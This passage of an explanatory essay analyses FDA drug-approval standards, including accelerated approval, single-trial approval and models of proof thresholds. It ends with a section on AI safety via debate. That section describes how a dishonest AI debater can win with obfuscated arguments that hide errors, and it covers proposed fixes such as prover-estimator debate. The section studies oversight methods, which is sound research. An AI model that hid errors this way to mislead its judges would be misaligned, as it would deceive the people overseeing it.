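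Hardly any patient gained five months, though. Forty-one of the 90 uses added no life, four appear to have shortened it, and only ten added half a year or more per patient. Three uses accounted for 68 percent of the total gain: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pemetrexed given with pembrolizumab for lung cancer. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab work in much the same way, by removing a brake on the immune system. If the FDA had required survival data for everything except these three uses, most of the gain would have remained, but nobody could have confidently written that exception in advance.

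Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000–150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. The cost per year of life gained varied widely by cancer, from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. For lymphoma, Medicare spent an extra $2.8 billion on drugs that, on these estimates, slightly reduced survival.

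Three of the six uses of the breast cancer drugs extended life. The FDA settled those cases after 16 months on average, while the uses without a survival benefit remained unresolved for 36. Few patients received the good drugs early because those drugs soon left the program, while the poor ones stayed in it and were given to more and more patients. *Factors in Time* reports the same pattern over thirty years, with a median time to full approval of 2.2 years for drugs that extended life and 3.7 years for the others.

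Confirmatory trials are slow partly because a company that suspects its drug doesn't work can keep selling it until the trial ends, while one whose drug works wants the result quickly. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life fell by about a third. So much of the waste comes from slow confirmation, and the FDA could reduce it without giving up early approval. In 2022 Congress let the agency require that the confirmatory trial be under way at approval, and gave it a quicker procedure for withdrawals. All the approvals in this study came before that law.

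Some of the assumptions behind these estimates favor the drugs, and others count against them. When insurance records could not distinguish between two uses of a drug, Naci and colleagues generally assigned the patient to the one that extended life. But they counted no benefit from drugs without survival data, and they left out everyone under 65. The estimates also omit nonfatal side effects, which are common with cancer drugs.

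Companies can also sell a cancer drug on indirect evidence through regular approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports, from a study in *JAMA*, that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates. Regular approval does not carry the same obligation to confirm the benefit, so tightening accelerated approval could push more companies toward it.

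### One trial plus confirmatory evidence

Until 1997 the FDA generally read the 1962 law as requiring two controlled trials. Congress then amended the law to let the agency accept one trial along with "confirmatory evidence", if the agency judges that together they establish effectiveness. The law does not define confirmatory evidence. It may come from trials of the drug in a related disease, data on similar drugs, animal studies, research on how the drug works, or the records of patients in ordinary care.

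This relaxation differs from accelerated approval because it reduces the number of trials required, whether they measure survival directly or rely on a surrogate. The FDA gives up a second trial that could show whether the first result was a fluke or depended on the particular hospitals and patients involved.

The FDA has increasingly used its power to approve drugs with fewer pivotal trials. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* compares 273 drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017. It finds that later approvals were based on fewer pivotal trials, and that those trials were longer but less rigorously designed. The share of approvals supported by at least two pivotal trials fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to about 53% in 2015–17.

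Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) extended the count to 2024 in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. In 2016, 59 percent of new drugs were supported by three or more trials. From 2017 the most common number was one, though single-trial approvals were not yet a majority that year. Kaplan, Koong and Irvin (2023), in *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, counted 19 among the year's 46 approvals. By 2021, 76 percent of approvals rested on a single trial. In 2024, 69 percent did, and only 6 percent had three or more.

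Narayan and colleagues also report that the average number of trials fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, but the averages look less reliable than the percentages. One diabetes drug with nine trials raised the 2023 average from 1.85 to 2.49. If each drug counted once, a single drug could raise the average that much only in a year with about eleven approvals, but the FDA approved 55 that year. Drugs with many trials seem to have been counted several times.

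The decline is real, but its cause is uncertain. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 encouraged the FDA to be flexible, and the pandemic disrupted trials in 2020 and 2021. The mix of drugs also matters, because single trials have long been normal for cancer and rare diseases. If companies develop more of those drugs, the average number of trials per drug will fall even if the FDA treats each disease exactly as before. Narayan and colleagues found that the main evidence still came from late-stage trials, but there were fewer of them, and companies had not replaced the missing ones with earlier, smaller trials.

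### The 2026 default

In February 2026 FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's center for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for approval. According to *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, a company previously had to persuade the FDA that a second trial was unnecessary or infeasible, whereas now the FDA has to decide that one is needed. The company still has to prove that its drug works.

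Prasad and Makary gave several reasons. Biologists now understand far more about how drugs act, so a trial is rarely the only evidence that a drug works. A pivotal trial costs $30–150 million and can take years. A second trial doesn't help if it repeats the first one's bad design. Reviewers can also examine a single trial more closely. Prasad and Makary predicted a surge in drug development.

The point about design is right, but it doesn't justify relying on a single trial, because the FDA could insist on a good comparison treatment and a meaningful outcome in both trials. The point about biology is stronger. Still, researchers understand the mechanisms of cancer comparatively well, and many cancer drugs with a plausible mechanism and promising results on a surrogate measure have failed to extend life. Imatinib, the example given of a drug with an unmistakable effect, would have passed almost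 any test. Most drugs have modest effects, and a second trial is most useful for those.

The savings are also hard to estimate. Gibson Dunn puts the cost of a second trial higher, at $50–500 million, and the time at two to four years. But if a company runs its two trials at the same time, the second adds little delay, though it still costs money.

Prasad and Makary allowed for exceptions. The FDA may still ask for more trials if a drug works in a vague or unspecific way, if the outcome is short-term, changeable or a surrogate, or if the first trial has some other weakness. Applied strictly, those exceptions would cover many psychiatric drugs and painkillers, and could cover any drug tested on tumour size alone.

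Critics objected to how the policy was announced as much as to its content. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and what data supported the decision. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer work for many years, said he left the agency partly because of the change and how it was announced. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the approach was reasonable but wanted far more detail, and noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial with supporting evidence.

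Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official*, objected most directly to the policy itself. He had worked on drugs that did very well in their first study and worse in the second. Under the new default, the second study might never happen. He did not say how many such drugs there were, and the argument depends on that number.

In *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, doubted that the stated rule mattered much, given how unevenly the FDA was applying its standards. In March 2026 the agency approved leucovorin for a rare folate disorder based on published case reports and a literature review, without a trial. Over the preceding eight months it had also turned away about 20 drugs for rare diseases. The newsletter noted that Prasad and Makary offered no evidence for the surge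 they expected.

### Where the policy stands

Prasad and Makary set out the policy in a medical journal opinion article, which was not binding. Prasad's departure from the FDA became public in March 2026, and Makary resigned that spring. But the FDA kept the policy, and on June 24, under an acting commissioner, it published revised draft guidance that treats one trial plus confirmatory evidence as the ordinary route for all types of drugs.

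The draft is more cautious than the article. The FDA generally expects either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong confirmatory evidence, which would usually come from other controlled trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs in the same class. If a company has only laboratory work and early studies to support its one trial, that trial should measure an outcome such as death or irreversible illness in a broad group of patients, with consistent results. The FDA may also require a stricter statistical threshold than usual if there was little reason to expect the drug to work. In the article, Prasad and Makary had listed animal models and mechanistic science as possible confirmation without saying how good the trial would then have to be.

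In other respects the draft loosens the rules. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the FDA has removed its 2019 statement that two trials are more convincing than one. When reviewers recommend a second trial, the company can now propose a better single trial instead. For severe or rare diseases without good treatments, the FDA may accept a weaker statistical result than usual. The FDA justifies this by the risk of rejecting or delaying an effective drug, the harm it denied in 1973.

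Comments on the draft closed on September 22, and in early December it was still a draft. By then the FDA had changed leaders again. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November, and that Brenner was replacing Kyle Diamantas, who had been acting commissioner since May. Some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term. A new leader could drop the default without asking Congress, because the 1997 law allows single-trial approval but does not require it.

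Companies also sell drugs outside the United States. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are exceptionally compelling, and that in September 2026 their leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". If Europe still wants two trials for a drug, the company may run both, in which case the American change will save it little.

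### Which errors changed?

User fees shortened a delay that had kept working drugs from patients, but they also increased the number of unsafe drugs approved, probably by a small amount. Accelerated approval had a large effect on both delays and mistaken approvals. It gave patients earlier access to at least 27 cancer treatments that extended life, but it also led tens of thousands of older patients to take drugs that did not help them live longer. These were not necessarily all false approvals, because some of the drugs may have relieved symptoms and some trials may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

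The effect of dropping the second trial is much harder to judge. Counts of trials don't show how the drugs performed after approval. Comparing drugs approved on one trial with drugs approved on two would mislead, because the FDA tends to accept a single trial when the disease is serious or the result is striking. Those drugs might later do better than average even if relaxing the rule was a mistake, or worse because their patients are so ill.

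The effect on drug loss is even harder to judge. Narayan and colleagues note that the FDA approved more new drugs a year as the number of trials fell, which is what Peltzman would have predicted. But their series begins in 2016, when approvals were unusually low at 22, and approvals had already reached 46 in 2017. It is also too early to judge from the 2026 default, because a drug usually takes more than seven years to develop. Most approvals already rested on one trial before the announcement, so any surge would have to come from the diseases where two trials were still normal.

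## How strict should a proof requirement be?

Whether the FDA should require one successful trial or two depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad drug than to reject a good one. It also depends on how many of the tested drugs work, and the rule itself affects which drugs companies choose to test.

### The threshold

Suppose the FDA has read all the evidence on Tarvolin, the invented heart drug, and puts the probability that it works at p. If the FDA approves it, there is a 1 − p chance of a false approval, which costs C_FA. If the FDA refuses it, there is a chance p of a false rejection, which costs C_FR. Both costs are harm to patients, in some common unit such as years of healthy life. Approval is the better bet when p × C_FR is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to

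p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If a false approval and a false rejection are equally bad, the FDA should approve any drug that is more likely than not to work. If a false approval is three times as bad as a false rejection, the FDA should approve Tarvolin only if the probability that it works is above 75 percent. But if Tarvolin treats a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it, a false rejection might be four times as bad as a false approval, and then any probability above 20 percent is enough.

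Statisticians describe a trial by two numbers. The significance level is the chance that a useless drug passes, and the power is the chance that an effective drug passes. To calculate the probability that a drug that passed is effective, the FDA also needs to know what fraction of all drugs in trials are effective.

### One trial or two

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidate drugs, 300 work. Each trial has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a useless drug and a 90 percent chance of passing one that works.

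| | One success required | Two successes required |
|---|---|---|
| Good drugs approved | 270 | 243 |
| Good drugs rejected | 30 | 57 |
| Useless drugs approved | 17.5 | 0.4 |
| Useless drugs rejected | 682.5 | 699.6 |

When only one trial is required, 94 percent of the drugs that pass are good. A second trial stops about 17 more useless drugs but also 27 more good ones, so it reduces the total harm only if approving a useless drug does more than about 1.6 times (27 ÷ 17.1) as much harm as rejecting a good one.

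The threshold formula gives the same answer. A second trial changes the FDA's decision only for drugs that pass the first and fail the second. Of these 44 drugs, 27 (61 percent) work. Rejecting them is right only if the threshold is above 61 percent, which again means a cost ratio above 1.6.

That does not include the cost of the trials themselves. About 288 drugs pass the first trial and need a second. At the $30–150 million per trial that Prasad and Makary cite, the second trials would cost $9–43 billion in total, or $0.5–2.5 billion for each useless drug they stop. If companies run the two trials one after the other, the 243 good drugs that pass both also reach patients later.

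The answer changes a lot with the share of drugs that work.

| Share that work | Extra good drugs rejected | Extra useless drugs stopped | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 21.9 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 27 | 17.1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 45 | 12.2 | 3.7 |
| 70% | 63 | 7.3 | 8.6 |

If only one drug in ten works, a second trial is worth having even if false rejections are twice as bad as false approvals. If seven in ten work, it is worth having only if false approvals are almost nine times as bad as false rejections. The case for a second trial therefore weakens as the share of drugs that work rises, so someone who thinks modern biology has made companies better at picking drugs has a reason to want fewer trials.

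Requiring two separate successes also uses patients inefficiently. If the company put them all into one trial of twice the size, and the FDA set the bar so that a useless drug had the same 6 in 10,000 chance of passing, a good drug would pass about 91 percent of the time instead of 81 percent. The FDA would reject 26 good drugs instead of 57, without approving any more useless ones. But its decision would then depend on one protocol and one set of hospitals.

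### Matching the standard to the disease

Drug trials usually use a significance level of 2.5 percent and enroll enough patients for 80 or 90 percent power, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, worked out which significance levels would do patients the least harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in a working paper with the same title, give the method and results for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

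They assumed that a drug either has a modest benefit or does nothing and has side effects, with a 50 percent chance of each. For the cost per patient of rejecting a good drug, they used the severity of the disease, calculated as

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

A year lived with disability is a year of illness, weighted by how bad it is. Mild anemia has a weight of 0.005 and untreated terminal cancer 0.519. To estimate the harm of approving a useless drug, they applied the same formula to injuries from medical treatment, and got 0.07 for every drug. They also counted harm during the trial. Patients taking a useless drug suffer its side effects, and each additional patient in the trial delays an effective drug for everyone else. They then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest total expected harm.

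| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Chance a useless drug passes | Chance a good drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 98.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 98.5% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 2,374 | 1.4% | 98.2% |
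| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

The 2.5 percent level was too strict for twenty of the diseases and too lax for the other five. In the published article, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

For most diseases, the study is at least as much a case for bigger trials as for lower standards. In the same setup, a conventional trial with 90 percent power needs 1,345 patients per group, and the best trial is larger than that for 22 of the 25 diseases. Nearly all of these larger trials would miss less than 2 percent of good drugs, while conventional trials miss 10 to 20 percent.

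The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60 percent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50, the best level would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, so a useless drug would be more likely than not to pass. They don't give figures for lower shares, but their equations yield about 11 percent if 30 percent of the drugs work. If 10 percent work, the equations yield about 4 percent, which is close to current practice even though pancreatic cancer is one of the deadliest cancers.

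The harm assigned to a false rejection is also probably too high. It equals the full severity of the disease, as if a good drug would relieve all of it, but many cancer drugs extend life by a few months. If a drug relieved only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best level would again be about 4 percent. A single figure of 0.07 for side effects also can't be right for both a harsh chemotherapy and a mild pill. I trust the ranking of diseases much more than the numbers, since any reasonable estimates of these harms will justify taking more risks with pancreatic cancer than with prostate cancer.

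The FDA has not adopted anything like this. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence about how likely a drug is to work. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the draft's first approach to trial design is to calibrate the trial to the usual false approval rate.

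### Drugs that companies choose not to test

So far the 1,000 candidate drugs have been the same under every rule. But suppose the FDA used a 27.9 percent significance level for pancreatic cancer, a trial cost $100 million, and approval was worth $1 billion to the company. A company that tested a sugar pill would collect $279 million on average, so companies would test more useless drugs and their share would soon rise above 50 percent.

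Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, treats the significance level as a way of keeping such companies out. The FDA announces its rule, and a company that already knows whether its drug works decides whether to pay for a trial. A company with a useless drug will go ahead only if its chance of passing, multiplied by the value of approval, exceeds the cost of the trial. The FDA can therefore deter it by setting the level below

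cost of the trial / value of approval

In the sugar pill example, any level below 10 percent is strict enough. In a lecture, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), Tetenov estimated this limit for a typical drug. The final stage of trials cost $119.2 million on average. For the value of approval, Tetenov used $802 million, which is what companies spent on research for each approved drug, because another study had found that average profits were about the same. Dividing the cost by the value gives a limit of 14.9 percent. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earned 5.5 times the average, so their limit is 2.7 percent.

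This justifies the usual levels better than the harm from the errors alone. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, an earlier version of the theory, considers a regulator who has no idea how many drugs work and wants to limit the worst expected loss. That regulator would choose a 5 percent level only if every false approval were 19 times as bad as every false rejection, or 102 times as bad if the regulator also takes into account how good or bad each drug is. Few people would defend a ratio like that, but a regulator might well want to discourage companies from gambling on useless drugs.

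By Tetenov's figures, requiring one trial at the 2.5 percent significance level deters a company that knows its drug is useless, unless approval is worth more than about $4.8 billion. A second trial adds little deterrence, so the reason to require one has to be that it catches honest mistakes.

Requiring a second trial deters companies from testing some good drugs. Suppose each trial costs $100 million and a company is sure that its drug works. With one trial, the drug has a 90 percent chance of approval, so the company will go ahead if approval is worth more than $111 million. With two trials in sequence, the company spends $190 million on average for an 81 percent chance, so approval has to be worth at least $235 million. A drug for a rare disease that would earn $200 million gets tested under the first rule but not under the second, which results in a drug loss. The second trial isn't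 needed to keep useless drugs out of this market, because with a $200 million prize, a company would pay for even one trial of a useless drug only if it had at least a 50 percent chance of passing.

A small company may also give up on a more valuable drug. It has to raise the $190 million from investors, who can't see everything the company knows and may reasonably suspect it of exaggerating.

Tetenov's argument therefore supports different levels of strictness for different markets. Drugs with huge potential sales need a strict test, because the potential profit encourages companies to test bad drugs in the hope of passing by luck. Drugs for rare diseases can have a lenient one. As Tetenov points out, the Orphan Drug Act instead changes the incentives, by lowering the cost of trials for rare diseases and raising the reward. A regulator with some idea of the mix of good and bad drugs should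 also be a little more lenient than the level that deters every bad drug. This lets in a few slightly bad drugs but gives all the good ones a better chance of passing.

Deterrence also makes it hard to learn how many candidate drugs work. If a strict rule keeps useless drugs out of trials, the remaining drugs will look good, and the FDA may conclude that it can relax the rule. But the useless drugs are absent because of the rule, and nobody can count them.

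Companies may also try to get several chances at approval from one trial. If Tarvolin's maker tests it against five unrelated outcomes, and a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing each test, it has about a 12 percent chance of passing at least one. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that the right correction depends on what the extra tests cost. If five outcomes cost no more to study than one, the FDA should make each test stricter. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of outcomes, no correction is necessary, because the company pays in full for each chance.

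### Small companies and large ones

Companies know something about their drugs before the main trials, but not everything. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) models a company that has a better first guess about its drug than the FDA and can run up to two public experiments. After each result, the company applies for approval, experiments again or gives up. The FDA can deter applications for the worst drugs, but it has trouble separating acceptable drugs from those just below its standard, so it still approves some drugs it should reject and rejects some it should approve.

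Which companies benefit from these errors depends on how long they have been testing. Experiments are a bigger burden for a small company, so it is tempted to apply early with a mediocre drug. The FDA expects this and rejects more early applications from small companies, including some for good drugs. But if a small company has paid for a long series of experiments, the FDA takes this as a sign of confidence and approves more readily, so more bad drugs get through. The pattern is reversed for large companies. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support for the predictions about false approvals in 25 years of FDA decisions.

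The researchers did not test the predictions about false rejections because they could not find enough cases. Most drugs that other countries approve eventually win approval in the United States too, and identifying a good drug that every country rejected would require data that probably don't exist. Their basic model also excludes the case that matters most for drug loss, in which a company abandons a good drug. In the model, companies give up only on drugs that the FDA could never have accepted, though the researchers note that good drugs might be abandoned if it allowed more experiments. Their database does show how many decisions companies make before the FDA makes any. Of 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing, companies had submitted only 2,789, or one in six.

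### Giving up too early

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, assume that the company knows no more than the FDA. The company pays for research as it goes, and everyone sees the results, which raise or lower the probability that the drug works. The company wants approval whether or not the drug works. It stops research when the probability is high enough for approval or too low to justify paying for more.

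Suppose research is free and the FDA approves any drug that is at least 75 percent likely to work. Companies will stop testing a drug as soon as it reaches 75 percent, and will abandon it only when it is certainly useless. If 300 of 1,000 drugs work, 400 will win approval, including all 300 good ones and 100 useless ones. But a 75 percent threshold implies that a false approval is three times as bad as a false rejection, so the harm from the 100 useless drugs cancels out the benefit of the 300 good ones. Patients are no better off than if the FDA had approved nothing, and the companies get all the benefit.

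A regulator who cares only about patients will want more evidence than the threshold formula requires. A drug exactly at the threshold is worth nothing to patients on average, so patients lose nothing by waiting for another result. But the company pays for that result. If the FDA can keep asking for more evidence, companies will expect each approval to cost more and will give up sooner when early results are disappointing. According to Wardell, this happened with Squibb's aspirin trial.

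Henry and Ottaviani show that the FDA can do better by committing to a standard in advance. The best standard is lower than the one it would later be tempted to insist on, because companies then continue testing despite some bad results, and patients get drugs that would otherwise have been abandoned. Companies gain too. Henry and Ottaviani associate this arrangement with the period after 1962, when the FDA could set standards for each stage of testing before the research began. If they are right, the law had an advantage that most of its critics missed, but only when reviewers kept to the standards they had announced.

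Even when the FDA commits to a standard of proof, companies abandon research too early if it is expensive. This happens least when the FDA has to make a final decision on whatever evidence companies bring. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that this weaker form of regulation is best for society if research is expensive enough, although they count company profits as part of society's gain. In other cases, they find that a regulator who counts the cost of research should be stricter, to discourage companies from testing unpromising drugs on patients.

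Tetenov's model supports a stricter rule than this one does because the two make opposite assumptions about what companies know. If companies can tell that a drug is useless before the main trials, a lenient rule will attract useless drugs. If they can't, a strict rule mostly makes them give up on uncertain drugs, some of which work. Companies' actual knowledge is probably somewhere in between, and it varies by disease. A company with a new antibiotic can learn a lot from tests in a laboratory dish, while a company with a new antidepressant may know very little until it has treated hundreds of people.

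### Between yes and no

In all of these models, the FDA either approves or rejects a drug, usually permanently. In practice, it can also approve a drug provisionally, approve it only for some patients, or monitor it after it goes on sale.

Suppose the FDA thinks Tarvolin has a 60 percent chance of working, and a false approval is three times as bad as a false rejection. The threshold for approval is 75 percent, so the FDA should reject the drug. Now suppose it can approve Tarvolin for three of the fifteen years the drug would normally be on sale, and withdraw it if a further trial fails. A false approval then does a fifth of the harm, which makes it 0.6 times as bad as a false rejection. The threshold falls to 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5 percent, so the FDA should approve the drug.

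That calculation assumes that the company would drop Tarvolin if the FDA refused it. If the company would finish the trial anyway, refusal deprives patients of a good drug for three years instead of fifteen. The harm from a false rejection then also falls to a fifth, and the threshold returns to 75 percent. Provisional approval is therefore most useful when refusal would end the research. Its value also depends on how promptly the FDA withdraws drugs that don't work. If the FDA took ten years to remove a useless Tarvolin, the threshold would be 67 percent and the FDA should refuse the drug after all. Confirmatory trials for cancer drugs have been slow and some DESI cases lasted decades, which suggests that late withdrawal is a serious problem.

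Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study the best mix of testing before sale and learning afterwards, when the regulator can withdraw a drug after enough bad news. Manski, in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, treats approval as a decision repeated with each new group of patients, so the regulator can start by giving a drug to only some of them. Suppose Tarvolin might save up to 30 lives per 1,000 patients or cause up to 10 deaths. Refusing it risks losing 30 lives, and giving it to everyone risks losing 10. If 75 percent of patients get it, the worst loss is 7.5 lives, whether the drug helps or harms. Choosing those patients at random would also create a comparison group, so the FDA would learn more before the next decision. But many patients would object to a lottery, and this method ignores how likely each outcome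 is.

Restricted approval works when the harm from each kind of error differs between patients. A false rejection does more harm to patients with no other treatment. If a false approval would be equally bad for them, their threshold is 50 percent, and the FDA could approve Tarvolin for them at 60 percent while refusing it for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention a similar idea, adaptive licensing, which European regulators were piloting when they wrote. In the United States, though, a restriction on the label may not keep other patients from getting the drug, because doctors are free to ignore it.

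Monitoring after sale is best at finding rare injuries like those from practolol. Prasad and Makary announced the one-trial default together with a plan to collect better data on all drugs and devices on the market. Those data could make up for some of the safety information a second trial would have provided. But they are a poor substitute for a second test of whether the drug works, because doctors may not notice that a drug does nothing.

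## How would an AI debate refuse credit to arguments that cannot be checked?

Under the 1962 law, a company with inconclusive evidence can't get its drug approved, even if the drug works. An AI debate can have a similar rule, under which a debater loses for relying on an argument that nobody can check, even if the claim is true. The first designs for AI debate had no such rule, because researchers expected the other debater to find any error that mattered.

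### Trusting an argument after seeing a small part of it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system learns from its wins and losses. Irving and colleagues hoped this would reward honesty because they hypothesized that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

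They also explained how a judge could rely on an argument far too long to read. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below 1,000, of which there are 168. Suppose one debater, the proposer, says there are 170 and has to give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so at least one of the proposer's counts must be wrong, and the other debater, the critic, picks that half. The proposer splits it again, the critic again picks a wrong half, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. If the proposer had said 168 and counted honestly, the critic would have had no wrong half to pick.

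A range of a trillion numbers would take only about forty rounds. The debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but if both sides choose well, that path is evidence about the whole tree. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a recent version of this hope, in which the judge needs to inspect only about log n bits for a problem of size n, so doubling the size of the problem adds very little reading.

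But the critic's task may be much harder than the judge's. The critic has to know how many primes each half contains to identify the half with the error. Irving and colleagues gave both debaters unlimited computing power in their proofs, but an actual critic might know that 170 is wrong without knowing which half is responsible.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both debaters and the judge. The researchers changed the rules to fix several weaknesses. For example, they let debaters cross-examine each other to stop a dishonest one from shifting between two meanings of an ambiguous statement. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate. A dishonest debater could often produce one. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, but could only say that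 each step had a small chance of being wrong.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors, but doesn't reveal them. Suppose the dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into two claims: that no prime factor lies below a certain size, and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if the honest debater could reliably say which one, they could also factor the number, which is far beyond ordinary computers. If the debaters keep splitting, the judge ends up looking at a narrow range that almost certainly contains no factor.

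The honest debater offers a proof that the fast test works. The dishonest debater can answer with the same complaint, that the proof has an error somewhere but nobody can say where. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that errors in the proof would be much easier to find than factors. They found it harder to tell honest and dishonest arguments apart in their physics questions, where the honest arguments were also long. Two of these had reached around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

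Spot checks don't help much. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, exactly one of them is false, and the judge checks 100 at random. There is a 99 percent chance that all 100 are correct. A judge who began with even odds that the argument was sound, rather than having one false step, would be only 50.3 percent confident in it after finding no error. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 9,500 steps, which is nearly as much work as checking the whole argument.

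Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make the conclusion false. They thought many important decisions would have neither kind of argument behind them.

### Who loses when nobody can find the error?

If the critic has to find the error, a dishonest proposer can win approval for a false claim with an obfuscated argument that hides the error well enough. The 1938 Act placed a similar burden on officials, since a drug could go on sale if none of them objected in time.

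The rules could instead require the proposer to write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) worked out this approach, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains it with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer records every study it found, every judgment about a study's methods and every calculation, in steps simple enough for a person to judge. The critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The critic can find any error because going through the whole record takes about as much computation as writing it. The honest side therefore wins without much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with far more computing power.

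The difficulty is that the full argument may be too long to write out for every question in training. An AI system might solve a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which takes another 1,000 steps to justify to a person, for a total of a million steps. The proposer could write only the first 1,000 steps and then expand the one that the critic disputes, which takes 2,000 steps. But if one of the first 1,000 is false and neither debater knows which, the critic has to see all of them expanded, which takes the full million.

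Under a third possible rule, the proposer loses when neither side can locate an error. The proposer doesn't have to write out everything, but has to choose an argument in which a hidden error would matter less. This rule is the closest counterpart to the burden of proof on a drug company.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced rules of this kind to a general audience. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the full mathematics, which they revised in July 2026. The proposer, now called the prover, faces an estimator, who gives probabilities instead of looking for the error. The debate runs as follows:

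1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely the main claim is to be true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. After an agreed number of splits, d, the judge decides directly whether the last subclaim is true.

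The prover receives a small reward at the start with a chance equal to the estimator's probability for the prover's answer, so a probability of 70 percent earns the reward 70 percent of the time. After each split, the prover is scored on the difference between the estimator's old probability for the claim and the probability that the new numbers imply. The prover gains in proportion to the difference if it is in the direction the prover named, and loses if it is in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the new numbers. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes grow each round, so an estimator that is caught late can't keep what it won by lying early.

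Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false claim by splitting it into 100 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 99 percent. These probabilities are consistent with exactly one subclaim being false, so the prover earns nothing for the split. The prover then picks a subclaim and says that 99 percent is too low. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge finds the subclaim true and the prover gains 0.01. In the other case, it is false and the prover loses 0.99, so the prover gains nothing on average.

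The estimator in this example has done very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare its job to code review. A reviewer who can't find the bug in a tangled program can still doubt that the program works and ask for tests. The programmer loses if they can't show that any of these doubts is unreasonable.

### Completeness and soundness

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two properties of these rules. The first is completeness, which means that an honest debater with a true claim can win. When completeness fails, the debate can falsely reject a true claim. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and can split the claim in a stable way, the prover can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Here d is again the number of splits, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

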